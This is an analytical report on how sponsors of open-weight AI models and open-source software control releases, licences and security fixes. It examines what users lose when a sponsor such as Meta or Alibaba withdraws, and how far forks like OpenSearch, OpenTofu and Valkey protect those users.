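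RedMonk finds that Chinese sponsors typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. It believes that safety reviews caused most of the early delays and that the reasons are now mainly commercial. Safety work accounted for at least some of the delay in releasing Muse Spark's weights. Meta explains in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the open version extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, as users run them without the protections built into Meta's services. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point.

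The sponsor also chooses which model sizes to release. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta released it in two numerical formats but no smaller versions (Digital Matters, *Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Meta advertises that the model runs on a desktop, by which it means two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so even these machines need a compressed version. A researcher with one ordinary graphics card can use Muse Glimmer, a separate 30-billion-parameter model, but can't assume that it behaves like Muse Spark Open.

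Meta's release contains only the finished model. Meta could also have included an untuned checkpoint, a copy saved before the model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders could then have compared the two to measure what the safety training changed. The sponsor also decides whether to release the training data.

Finally, the sponsor decides who gets a model before its release. Seven hosting companies, including Groq and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day it came out, and Apple's software was ready to run it. These companies and Apple presumably had early access. A hosting company that Meta didn't choose would have had to start preparing on launch day, when its competitors were already offering the model.

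### Android and the timing of security fixes

Delays are more dangerous when people are waiting for a security fix. Google pays for most of Android's development and publishes the source code for others to use. GrapheneOS, a non-profit project, uses it to make a more secure version of Android for Google's Pixel phones.

In March 2025, Google announced that it would develop all of Android in private and publish the code once each version was finished, because its engineers had been wasting time reconciling a public copy of the code with an internal one. In June, it published Android 16 without the device-specific files that independent developers had used to support Pixels. Google argued that the public version should not be tied to particular hardware and offered a virtual phone for testing instead. GrapheneOS had to reconstruct the missing files. Since 2026, Google has published the main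 source code only twice a year, which it says suits its development process and gives manufacturers a more stable base.

Google also changed its security updates. It shares fixes privately with phone makers before publishing them, to give the manufacturers time to prepare updates. In 2025, it began reserving most monthly updates for the most dangerous flaws and leaving most other fixes for larger quarterly updates. Many manufacturers had struggled to ship every fix each month, and this lets them deal with the most urgent problems first.

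GrapheneOS objected that fixes now stayed private for several months. Many companies could see them during that time, and a leak would show attackers where the flaws were. The project obtained early access through a phone manufacturer and offered its users the fixes in a separate, optional version. But it was not allowed to publish the source code until Google did, so users who wanted the fixes early had to run code that outsiders could not yet inspect.

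Google's reasons make sense for a company that has to coordinate hundreds of manufacturers. GrapheneOS kept the same access rights to Android's published code throughout, but those rights did not help with fixes that Google had yet to publish. A sponsor that discovers a serious flaw in an open-weight model could face the same choice about whom to tell first. It would also be less able to repair copies already in use, since it can't update them remotely.

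### What the licences allow

The licence is the one part of a sponsor's control that continues after the download. Terms vary widely, even between models from the same company:

| Model | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Meta's own licence, with a revenue threshold and forbidden uses |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | More restrictive than the licence for Kimi K2 |
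| Qwen 3.8-Max, large version | 2.4 trillion | Restricts commercial use |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, small version | 27 billion | Apache |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | MIT |

Apache and MIT, both standard open source licences, set no revenue threshold, forbid no particular uses and place no conditions on a model's outputs. Meta and Alibaba release small models on such terms but restrict the large ones, which are worth more to companies that sell access. DeepSeek, however, released R1, a very large model, on permissive terms in January 2025.

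Reports disagree about who has to pay for Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert reports a threshold of $20 million a month, counted across the whole business of any company that deploys the model.

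A hosting company with monthly revenue of $5 million would need an agreement under Riley's reading but not under Lambert's, while the reverse is true of a bank with monthly revenue of $50 million that built the model into its own app. Meta's announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley's reading seems more likely, because Lambert himself explains that sponsors use such thresholds to get a share of hosting revenue. A company that could fall under either rule should rely on the licence itself rather than a summary.

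Meta's earlier terms affected far fewer companies. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires a company to get a separate licence only if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. A start-up could therefore build on Llama 3.2 knowing that later growth wouldn't trigger the clause. Under the Muse threshold, as Riley describes it, a small hosting company can start for free but may have to negotiate once it has grown. By then its customers rely on the model, so Meta has a strong bargaining position. The company knows about the threshold when it invests and can plan for the negotiation, but it can't plan for the price.

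Riley reports that Meta also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses of Muse Spark Open and requires products built on the model to display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. The Llama 3.2 licence has a use policy too. Such rules give a sponsor legal grounds to act against misuse, but anyone willing to break them can still run the model.

The rules about outputs may matter more for further development. Lambert reads the Muse licence as applying its conditions to both the model's outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train another model on text from Muse Spark Open, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on R1's output. Anyone making the small version that Meta didn't release would probably need this technique. Derivatives can be subject to the licence even if they only change the file format. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*,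 repackaged for running the model locally, is listed under the same licence.

It is unclear how much of this Meta could enforce. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights, and an open source licence depends on copyright. Lambert adds that the Muse licence is untested in court, that almost nobody complies with such labelling rules, and that Meta will probably pursue only the worst violations. Large hosting companies are the most likely to comply anyway, because they are easy to sue and want early access to Meta's next model.

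## What happens when a sponsor withdraws

Early access to Meta's next model is useful only if Meta opens that model, and for most of 2026 nobody outside the company could be sure that it would. A sponsor withdraws when it decides to end or narrow its releases, maintenance, hosting or open terms. Users may need only an afternoon to adapt, or they may lose their product, depending on what the sponsor ends and what the users have kept.

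### Five kinds of withdrawal

| What the sponsor does | What users lose | What existing copies preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the next generation closed | Newer models that they can run, inspect and adapt | Everything already released |
| Tightens the terms | Later versions on the old terms | Earlier versions, normally under their original licence |
| Deletes hosted files | The official download and its documentation | The weights, if someone kept them and may share them |
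| Ends maintenance | Fixes, updates and technical help | The last version, including its faults |
| Dissolves the team | The people who know how to make a successor | The weights, but not the know-how |

When a sponsor doesn't release the weights of its next model, people who had planned to upgrade lose out, though not immediately. Their loss grows as newer models improve. A firm that sorts invoices with an old model may never notice the change.

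When a sponsor deletes a model from the hub, software that fetches it from there breaks immediately, but anyone with a copy can repair that quickly. Users who get a copy from a stranger can confirm that it is identical to the original if they noted the original file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents). Otherwise they have to trust whoever uploaded it.

When a sponsor tightens its terms, as Moonshot did between Kimi K2 and K3, people can usually keep using the older version. Software companies have also tightened their terms many times, and some of their users responded by starting forks.

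Ending maintenance matters less for weights than for software, because sponsors usually train a new model rather than repair one they have released. But the code around a model, its documentation and its support in the programs that run it all need upkeep. If outsiders find an easy way to make the model produce something dangerous, every copy keeps that weakness until its user adds a defence.

Dissolving the team can lead to all the other kinds of withdrawal, but it doesn't have to. In 2020 Mozilla laid off many of the people working on Rust, a programming language it had sponsored for a decade. The code stayed online under the same licence, so the case gives some idea of how much a sponsor's presence alone matters.

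### What Mozilla's exit did to Rust

The Rust programming language prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. A Mozilla employee started it as a personal project in 2006, and Mozilla assigned developers to it from 2009, hoping to improve its Firefox browser. By the first stable release in 2015, Rust had a core team of nine, and another 30 to 40 Mozilla developers contributed. Mozilla's income later came under pressure, and on 11 August 2020 it announced layoffs.

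Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, examined the activity of nearly 30,000 developers across 40,000 Rust projects between 2015 and 2022. They estimate that weekly commits (individual saved changes to code) immediately fell by 9%, and the growth trend dropped by 0.6 percentage points.

The second number looks small but may matter more. The data are weekly, so it presumably refers to growth per week. If so, half a year of slower growth would reduce activity by about 14%, and together with the initial fall would leave Rust 22% below its earlier path. Rust kept growing, but more slowly.

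Mozilla's own developers can't account for a 9% fall. Németh and Wachs identified 92 of them by their email addresses and found that they had made only 1.1% of commits in the first half of 2020. If all 92 had stopped work at once, that would explain about an eighth of the fall. Some Mozilla staff surely used private addresses, but even if the true share was three times as high, most of the fall would have come from people who had never worked for Mozilla.

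Lost labour alone also does not easily explain who stopped. Former Mozilla developers and their close collaborators resumed work fairly quickly, but developers with more distant connections to Mozilla cut back or stopped, and many had not recovered six months later. Fewer newcomers arrived, and fewer new projects started.

Németh and Wachs think Mozilla had served as a signal of Rust's quality and stability. Insiders could judge the language's prospects for themselves, but someone choosing a language for a new project had less to go on, and a well-known company's investment suggested that Rust would still be around in five years. The loss of colleagues explains the pattern less well, because it should have most affected the people who worked with them every day. Their simulation of developers deciding whether to contribute to an ecosystem with a sponsor reproduced the same broad pattern,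 which makes the signal explanation plausible, although other assumptions could perhaps produce the pattern too.

Lost labour probably mattered more than the 1.1% figure suggests. Mozilla's developers made 1.7% of commits to the most downloaded tenth of libraries, code that many others relied on. The data cover only libraries, so they may miss much of the staff's work on the language itself. Mozilla's withdrawal was also a single event in the first year of the pandemic, when programmers' working lives changed for many other reasons. But none of this easily explains why distant developers reacted more than close ones.

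In February 2021, Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft joined Mozilla in setting up a foundation to support Rust. It took six months for these companies to step in, and during that time anyone starting a project had reason to pick another language.

The effect should be similar for someone choosing a model family to build on. Outsiders invest in fine-tuning methods, hardware support and products, even though they don't contribute commits to the weights. If the signal matters as much as it seems to have done for Rust, a sponsor can discourage this investment just by appearing likely to leave, even while all its models remain available.

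### How often someone else takes over

Companies often leave open source projects. OpenStack is software for running cloud data centres, and companies write more than 90% of its code. Németh and Wachs cite research by Yuxia Zhang and colleagues (2022), which found that more than half of the companies that joined OpenStack in a certain version later withdrew. OpenStack could absorb these departures because many companies shared the work. Németh and Wachs also cite earlier research which found that when one company dominates a project, its departure often puts the project's survival at risk. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek may face the same risk because each has a single sponsor.

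The best figures on survival come from projects that lost individual developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It calculated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose loss would put the project in serious trouble. It measured this as the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half the files. For 57% of projects, that group was one person.

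A project counted as abandoned if everyone in this group had made their last commit at least a year before the project's most recent one. This happened to 315 projects, or 16%. Of those, 128 survived because at least one new developer took on a comparable role, and in 86% of these cases one newcomer was enough.

Both figures are approximate. About 18% of core developers had at some point taken a break of more than a year and come back, so some projects counted as abandoned may only have been paused. But the researchers left out projects labelled as unmaintained, which probably makes survival look more common than it is. Popular projects are also more likely than obscure ones to find someone to take them over.

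Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. Most took over because they used the software themselves. Their main difficulties were finding time and getting permission to change the official version, which the departed developers often still controlled.

A user with some free evenings can save a software project, but nobody can train the next Qwen that way. The 41% survival rate is more relevant to the things around a model that one person can maintain, such as a conversion tool or a set of tests.

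### Runway deletes Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022, the start-up Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was for a time one of the most widely used open-weight models. In August 2024, Runway removed all its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, without a detailed public explanation.

Programs and tutorials that pointed to Runway's page stopped working. People who had already downloaded the model were unaffected, and its licence allowed them to share it. Another account on Hugging Face soon hosted a copy, so most users only had to change the model's address in their code. Fine-tuned versions that other people had uploaded stayed online.

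Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 harmed users about as little as a withdrawal can, but it is less reassuring for safety. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained links to images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway never said whether it deleted the model for this reason. If it did, the deletion achieved little, because a sponsor can't recall a dangerous model while other people keep copies, even though those copies protect users if the sponsor changes its mind.

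### Meta goes from Llama to Muse and halfway back

Meta's withdrawal was slower and easier to see coming. It released Llama 4, its last major Llama generation, in April 2025. That July, in a public letter about "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

Meta released the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because it mainly powered Meta's own assistant and most outsiders couldn't pay to use it.

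Meta's stated reason was that the model was unsuitable for open release. The Decoder also suggests a commercial reason, which is that Meta's enormous spending on infrastructure and staff must eventually pay for itself. Both could be true. But Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said there were "plans to open-source future versions".

Meta kept that promise in part. When it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open model, Wang said the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would come next, according to Lambert. Meta released them in October as Muse Spark Open. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the release included software support for fine-tuning the model, so Meta evidently wanted people to build on it again.

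Meta said it returned to open releases because it wants people to be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and because open releases help advance safety work across the field. It also said the model had met the thresholds in its own risk framework. None of this explains why Muse Wonder, the stronger model Meta had launched a few days earlier, stayed closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance when discussing the company's approach.

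Meta still releases the weights of some models but now sells access to better ones. Users can no longer assume that its best models will be open, as they could with most of the Llama series. They also had to wait 18 months between Llama 4 and Meta's next large open model, and they could not plan around the wait because Meta had given no date.

### Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 and did not release the weights. Alibaba had not always opened its best models before then, though the web summary of Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) implies that it had by contrasting this release with "earlier Qwen flagships".

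Alibaba has long reserved the name "Max" for its top models, and it offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only through its own services. Park (2026), *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* ("Qwen's 2.4T flagship model, with fewer tokens and lower API prices than before"), reports that Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first Max model with public weights. The summary is more accurate if "flagship" includes the largest open model of a generation, such as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Alibaba called its flagship in April 2025. If "flagship" means the Max line, Alibaba released the weights of one model and then went back to keeping Max models closed.

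The change was still abrupt for anyone who had taken Qwen3.8-Max as the start of a new policy. When Alibaba launched that model, it promised to release its weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Three months later, the company announced Qwen4-Max without mentioning its weights. Park notes that Alibaba promised only smaller open models from the same generation, without giving sizes or dates.

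Alibaba gave no reason for withholding the weights. The obvious commercial reason is that everyone who wants Qwen4-Max now has to pay Alibaba, whereas Qwen3.8-Max users can go to another cloud provider. Stan reports that Alibaba added safety measures to the new model, and a company worried about misuse might also prefer to keep control of it. No public evidence favors one explanation over the other.

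Alibaba quickly kept its promise about smaller models. On 4 December it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes the model as designed for local use and coding. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so running it takes little compute. The weights of Qwen3.8-Max and its smaller relatives also remain available.

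Users of the open flagship mostly miss out on efficiency. In Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. Part of the drop comes from lower API prices, but Park reports that Qwen4-Max also needed 24 to 35% fewer tokens per task. On quality, it ranked first in only 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published.

Meta and Alibaba now both keep their best models closed, while their smaller or older ones are open. This fits the prediction that sponsors lose interest in giving models away as they approach the frontier. But two companies are too few to establish a rule, and one of them has changed course twice in a year.

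### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

A copy of a model will answer the same question as well in two years as it does today. But its training doesn't cover later events or new programming tools, and newer models can do work that it can't.

The last of these effects is the easiest to estimate. The evaluator METR measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If this length doubles every d months for new models, a model that has stood still for t months is behind by a factor of

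2^(t/d)

Mozilla fitted this kind of trend to METR's data in September 2026. It found a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, which gives the following factors:

| Time since the model was frozen | Behind new models if d = 3.9 | Behind new models if d = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| 18 months | 25 | 9.7 |
| 24 months | 71 | 21 |

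The 18-month row corresponds to the wait between Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open. On these trends, a model that led the open models at the start of such a wait would, by the end, handle tasks only a twenty-fifth as long as the newest open models could. Llama 4 was not the leading open model when it came out, so its users would have started even further behind.

It is easy to read too much into these factors. They compare the length of the tasks that models can complete, not how useful the models are. For someone whose tasks all take ten minutes, a model that can complete two-hour tasks is already good enough. METR's tasks also come largely from software work, where progress has been unusually fast. And users can improve a frozen model by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools.

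Oddly, open models would also overtake closed ones after roughly 11 months if both doubling times continued. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, which means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. Suppose the best open model can handle two-hour tasks and the best closed one can handle tasks of three and a half hours. A year later, new open models would handle tasks of about 17 hours and new closed ones about 16.

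That seems unlikely. Open developers learn partly from closed models, and it is easier to catch up than to lead. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method. The 3.9-month figure may reflect a period of catching up that can't last. If so, the lower factors in the table are the better guide to the longer term.

### The gap between open and closed models

When a sponsor closes its next model, how much users lose depends on how far the remaining open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

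The gap varies a lot around these averages. It shrinks whenever a strong open model comes out and widens again until the next one. By 1 September, according to Mozilla, it was 5 points on the same index. If the leading open sponsors stopped releasing models, the gap would grow by a month every month. After a year, users of the best open model would be more than 16 months behind the closed frontier. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete kept doubling at the rate Mozilla gives, the tasks these users could hand over would be about an eighth as long as those a closed model could handle.

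The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis from October 2026 in which open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best of them. In a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. Developers can tune their models for well-known benchmarks, so an overall index may understate the gap on less familiar work.

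A longer delay both helps and hurts safety. If open models are six months behind in cyber capabilities, defenders have six months to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as the best closed ones. But defenders who rely on open models are also six months behind. Hugging Face needed an open model when closed models refused to help it against an attack.

### Did rivals replace Meta?

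A sponsor's withdrawal does little lasting harm if another sponsor offers something just as good. After Meta's retreat, rivals appear to have done so easily. Four months after Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter by tokens had open weights. That August, DeepSeek also overtook Google in requests, the first time an open model had led that ranking. Mozilla, which collected these figures, notes that they cover only OpenRouter traffic. Among OpenRouter users, though, Meta's absence clearly did not drive people back to closed models.

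Meta's share of open-model tokens among OpenRouter's top ten had already fallen to zero by August 2025, eight months before it released its new flagship as a closed model. Users had left because other companies had better models. We can therefore learn little from this evidence about what happens when a sponsor withdraws while most of its users still want its models.

Many people who build on models did not switch away from Llama. Meta's remaining share of new derivatives in February 2026 suggests that they were still using it ten months after its last major release. For these users, existing copies of the models remained usable without new releases from Meta.

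The replacements were also almost all Chinese. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten came from Chinese developers. Lambert estimates that without two releases in mid-October, Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. A company or government agency that can't use Chinese models therefore had no good substitute for Meta's models for much of 2026. Lambert has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, which suggests many people were waiting for a Western one.

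Competition eventually filled the gap left by Llama 4, but Western users waited about a year and a half and got Western models that trailed the best Chinese ones. In the same week that Meta released Muse Spark Open, Reflection announced Beam and Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, although neither had published its weights when Meta did. Muse Spark Open was still behind Kimi K3, released in July, and GLM-5.3, released in August.

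Alibaba's partial withdrawal has so far affected the users who can most easily cope with it. Those who want a very large open model can still use one from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot. Alibaba has kept releasing small models, and the people who fine-tune these depend on Qwen the most.

Recent scores suggest Alibaba's users would be worse off if it stopped releasing open models. 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) ("35B! Alibaba opens the first Qwen4 model") reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability. Two rivals of similar size, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B, scored 20, as did Qwen3.8-27B, the small model Alibaba announced in August. Had Alibaba released nothing in December, its users would have gained nothing on this index by switching to either rival.

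This also limits what the doubling times can predict, because they come from a period when Alibaba and the other leading sponsors were all releasing models. If the sponsor that has been setting the pace leaves, its last model will look up to date among open models for longer, because the open models that would replace it will arrive later or not at all. Its users will still fall behind the closed models at the usual speed.

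## Forking: when users can carry on without the sponsor

When a sponsor withdraws from an open source software project, its users can sometimes carry on without it. They take the last version they have the right to use, rename it and develop it themselves. This separate line of development is called a fork. (GitHub also uses "fork" for the personal copies that people make to prepare a contribution.) If users could do the same with Qwen or Llama, later decisions by Alibaba or Meta would matter much less.

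### Why the right to fork should protect users

The argument has four premises:

1. Users hold a usable copy, so they have what they need to make the next version.
2. The licence lets them change the copy and share the result.
3. Enough skilled people will join to keep the fork going.
4. The sponsor knows all this and behaves well so that nobody has a reason to leave.

If the first three hold, users can rescue a project after its sponsor has let them down. The fourth would protect users even if nobody started a fork, because a sponsor that feared one would look after them.

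How much a sponsor should fear a fork depends on how likely it is and how much it would hurt. Suppose a company would gain G by moving its project to a stricter licence, and would lose L if users responded with a successful fork, which happens with probability p. On average, the company profits if

G > p × L

In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counts about 18 projects that companies have moved from open source licences to more restrictive ones since 2018, and only five lasting forks. Taken at face value, these counts put p, the probability of a lasting fork, at about 0.28, so relicensing is worthwhile for a company if it gains more than 28% of what a fork would cost it. The risk is probably higher for a widely used project, because people rarely fork software they don't need.

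### Three forks that followed a change of licence

Foster examined three of the five forks in detail: those of Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data; Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers; and Redis, a database that holds data in memory for speed. The sponsors, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, gave similar reasons for changing their licences, saying that other companies, often much larger, were making money from the software without doing a fair share of the work.

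She identified the employers of regular contributors, meaning people who made at least 10 changes to Elasticsearch or its fork during the period, or at least 5 to one of the others.

| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence change | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Sponsor's share of commits in the year before | 92% | 82% | 28% |
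| Sponsor's share of added lines in the year before | 96% | 93% | 80% |
| Who started the fork | Amazon | Companies that used Terraform | Redis contributors from several companies |
| Fork's regular contributors at first | 9 people, 7 of them from Amazon | 31 people at 11 organisations | 29 people at 10 companies |

Elastic's staff wrote at least 95% of the lines added to Elasticsearch both before and after the change, so the project had few outside contributors to lose. Amazon had to build OpenSearch almost from scratch, though it had two engineers who knew the code well, one of them hired from Elastic a few months earlier. Amazon employees wrote 80% of the lines added to OpenSearch in its first year. Their share had fallen to 63% by the year to September 2024, but one person at another company, Aiven, wrote about three-quarters of the lines added by regular contributors outside Amazon.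 For several years, users who left Elastic for OpenSearch therefore still had one dominant sponsor, Amazon.

OpenTofu had even less experience to draw on. Only two outsiders had contributed regularly to Terraform in the year before the licence change, and they had added 84 lines between them. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider. When it refused, 31 people did most of the work on the fork, and none of them had ever contributed to Terraform. Employees of Spacelift wrote 55% of the added lines, and employees of Env0 and Scalr brought the share to 80%. All three firms sell services built around Terraform, so the new licence threatened their business directly.

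Redis was different because outsiders did much of the work. In the year before the licence change, twelve regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits. (The sponsor's 80% of added lines comes largely from a few very big changes.) Within six months of the change, all twelve had stopped contributing. Valkey started eight days after the change, and 18 of its 29 regular contributors had worked on Redis before, some presumably too rarely to count among the twelve. Amazon employed 13 of the 29 and made about a third of the group's commits, so Valkey depended on one company much less than OpenSearch or OpenTofu did.

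The third premise therefore holds up better than one might expect. Amazon and Spacelift kept forks going with almost nobody who had worked on the original software. All three forks had at least one company that depended on the software for income and could pay engineers to learn it. Foster also observes that the two forks that began in the Linux Foundation had contributors from more companies than OpenSearch, which Amazon owned. PyTorch's move to a foundation had a similar effect on chip makers. But groups of companies started both Linux Foundation forks, so the foundation may have been as much a result of the broad support as its cause.

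Her figures cover contributions to the main code up to September 2024. They don't measure how many users switched or the planning and support work that isn't recorded in commits.

### The sponsors come back partway

Elastic offered Elasticsearch under an open source licence again in August 2024, and Redis did the same for its database in May 2025. Both chose the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to publish the modifications. The projects' original licences, Apache and BSD, did not require this, so cloud companies have less freedom than they used to. HashiCorp's Terraform has stayed under its restrictive licence, even after IBM completed its purchase of the company in February 2025.

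The forks continued anyway. Amazon gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, and OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the same organisation, in April 2025. Valkey has added substantially to the code it inherited. The Linux Foundation's *Valkey Enhances Efficiency, Security, and Modular Performance with 9.1 Release* describes a module that adds full-text and vector search, so that users no longer need a separate search system. The Foundation is promoting its own project, but adding features of this size takes a working development team.

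The forks may not have forced Elastic and Redis to back down. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said that the licence change had worked, since Amazon was by then fully invested in its own fork. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said that the company had achieved its goal because Amazon and Google now maintained a fork, although he admitted that the change had hurt relations with the community. Executives have an obvious reason to present a retreat as a success. But if Banon and Trollope meant what they said, L was small or even negative for their companies, because they wanted their biggest competitors to stop relying on their work.

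The threat of a fork didn't stop any of the three from changing its licence. Redis did so despite promising in 2018 that its database would stay under the BSD licence. Foster cites an analysis by RedMonk's Rachel Stephens, who found no evidence that relicensing improved companies' financial results, so the sponsors may also have misjudged G. The fourth premise is the weakest of the four for software.

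The second premise held, within limits. OpenTofu couldn't copy code from Terraform's later versions, so it had to write its own code for their features. In April 2024 HashiCorp accused it of copying code for one of those features, which OpenTofu denied. But a fork with many contributors and no single owner is harder to relicense than the original, because to change a license, a company usually needs to control both the project and the rights to other people's contributions. Users who have already been through one license change may value that protection more than a sponsor's promise.

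### Who fixes the flaws after a fork

A fork inherits the original's flaws, so two teams have to repair each one. How well this works depends on whether the teams talk to each other and whether both have people to make the repairs.

Redis and Valkey shared a very serious flaw, CVE-2025-49844. Anyone allowed to run scripts in the database could use it to break out of the scripting feature and take control of the server. The bug had been in the code for about 13 years, so it was already there when Valkey forked from Redis. According to *RediShell*, by the security company Wiz, three Wiz researchers found the flaw and reported it to Redis on 16 May 2025 through a hacking contest in Berlin. Redis announced and fixed it 20 weeks later, on 3 October, and Valkey released a fix the same day.

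Valkey's *Lua Use-After-Free may lead to remote code execution* (2025) has almost the same wording as the Redis advisory that Openwall (2025) reproduced, and both credit the same three people with finding the flaw. Neither names who wrote the fix, so Valkey's developers may have written their own or adapted Redis's. They almost certainly had early warning. Without it, attackers could have used Redis's announcement to locate the flaw in Valkey while its developers were still working on a fix.

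On 5 May 2026, Lakhani's *Security advisory* (2026) announced fixes for five more flaws in Redis and its add-on modules, all reported by outside researchers. At least two of these flaws also affected Valkey, and SUSE released corrected Valkey packages 13 days later (*Security update for valkey*, 2026). SUSE packages software that others develop, so the Valkey project may have released its own fix sooner.

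Valkey's February 2026 release fixed three flaws, including one in the messages that Valkey servers exchange, according to Fedora's *valkey-9.0.3-1.fc44* (2026). Another flaw, which might let an attacker run code on the server, affected versions as far back as 7.2, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-63639*. The 7.2 series began as a copy of Redis, so the faulty code may be older than the fork. As the two programs diverge, it will take more work to tell which flaws they share.

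The split between Apache OpenOffice and LibreOffice went much less smoothly. Oracle acquired OpenOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, when it bought the project's sponsor, Sun Microsystems. When Oracle's support weakened, part of the community started LibreOffice in September 2010. Oracle gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation in 2011.

Amel Bouziane-Leblond found that a document in either LibreOffice or OpenOffice could load outside content without asking the user. LibreOffice's developers fixed this by extending a prompt they already used for other links, and announced the flaw on 24 May 2023 (LibreOffice, *CVE-2023-2255 Remote documents loaded without prompt via IFrame*, 2023). OpenOffice released a new version that December with the flaw still in it. Its developers fixed the same problem only in version 4.1.16 (Apache OpenOffice, *CVE-2025-64401*), which was announced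 on 10 November 2025 (Apache OpenOffice, 2025).

OpenOffice users therefore waited nearly two and a half years after LibreOffice publicly described the weakness. The flaw was moderately severe, and Apache knows of no attacks that used it. OpenOffice has had other delays. heise online's *Because of security vulnerabilities* reports that Apache's board minutes for March 2025 listed three OpenOffice flaws that were more than a year old, and that recent work on the code consisted mainly of corrected typos and translations. Apache's security team said it was making progress on fixes.

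A fork protects only the users who hear about it and switch. LibreOffice was safer than OpenOffice, the program it was forked from, so the people at risk were those who had stayed with OpenOffice. LibreOffice's developers complained that technology sites still recommended OpenOffice, whose last new features date from 2014.

### Why a copy of a model is not enough to make the next one

Users of open-source software download the same source code that the sponsor's engineers edit to make the next version. Valkey's developers could therefore start the day after the fork with the same material as their counterparts at Redis. Model weights, by contrast, are the output of a training process that the sponsor usually keeps private. Outsiders can fine-tune a Qwen model, but that doesn't give them Alibaba's training programme.

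To continue that programme, they would need training data, code to prepare the data and run the training, people who know how to use both, and a lot of computing power. They could replace some of this with money, since text is available on the web and labs publish many of their methods. But the sponsor keeps private how it chose and filtered its data and what it learned from failed runs. NVIDIA's $6 billion deal with Poolside suggests how much this know-how is worth to a company that already has plenty of chips.

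The licence is a smaller obstacle to forking models under MIT or Apache terms, since anyone may build a successor on them. Under a licence like Muse Spark Open's, a fork stays bound by Meta's conditions, so its maker gains little independence from Meta.

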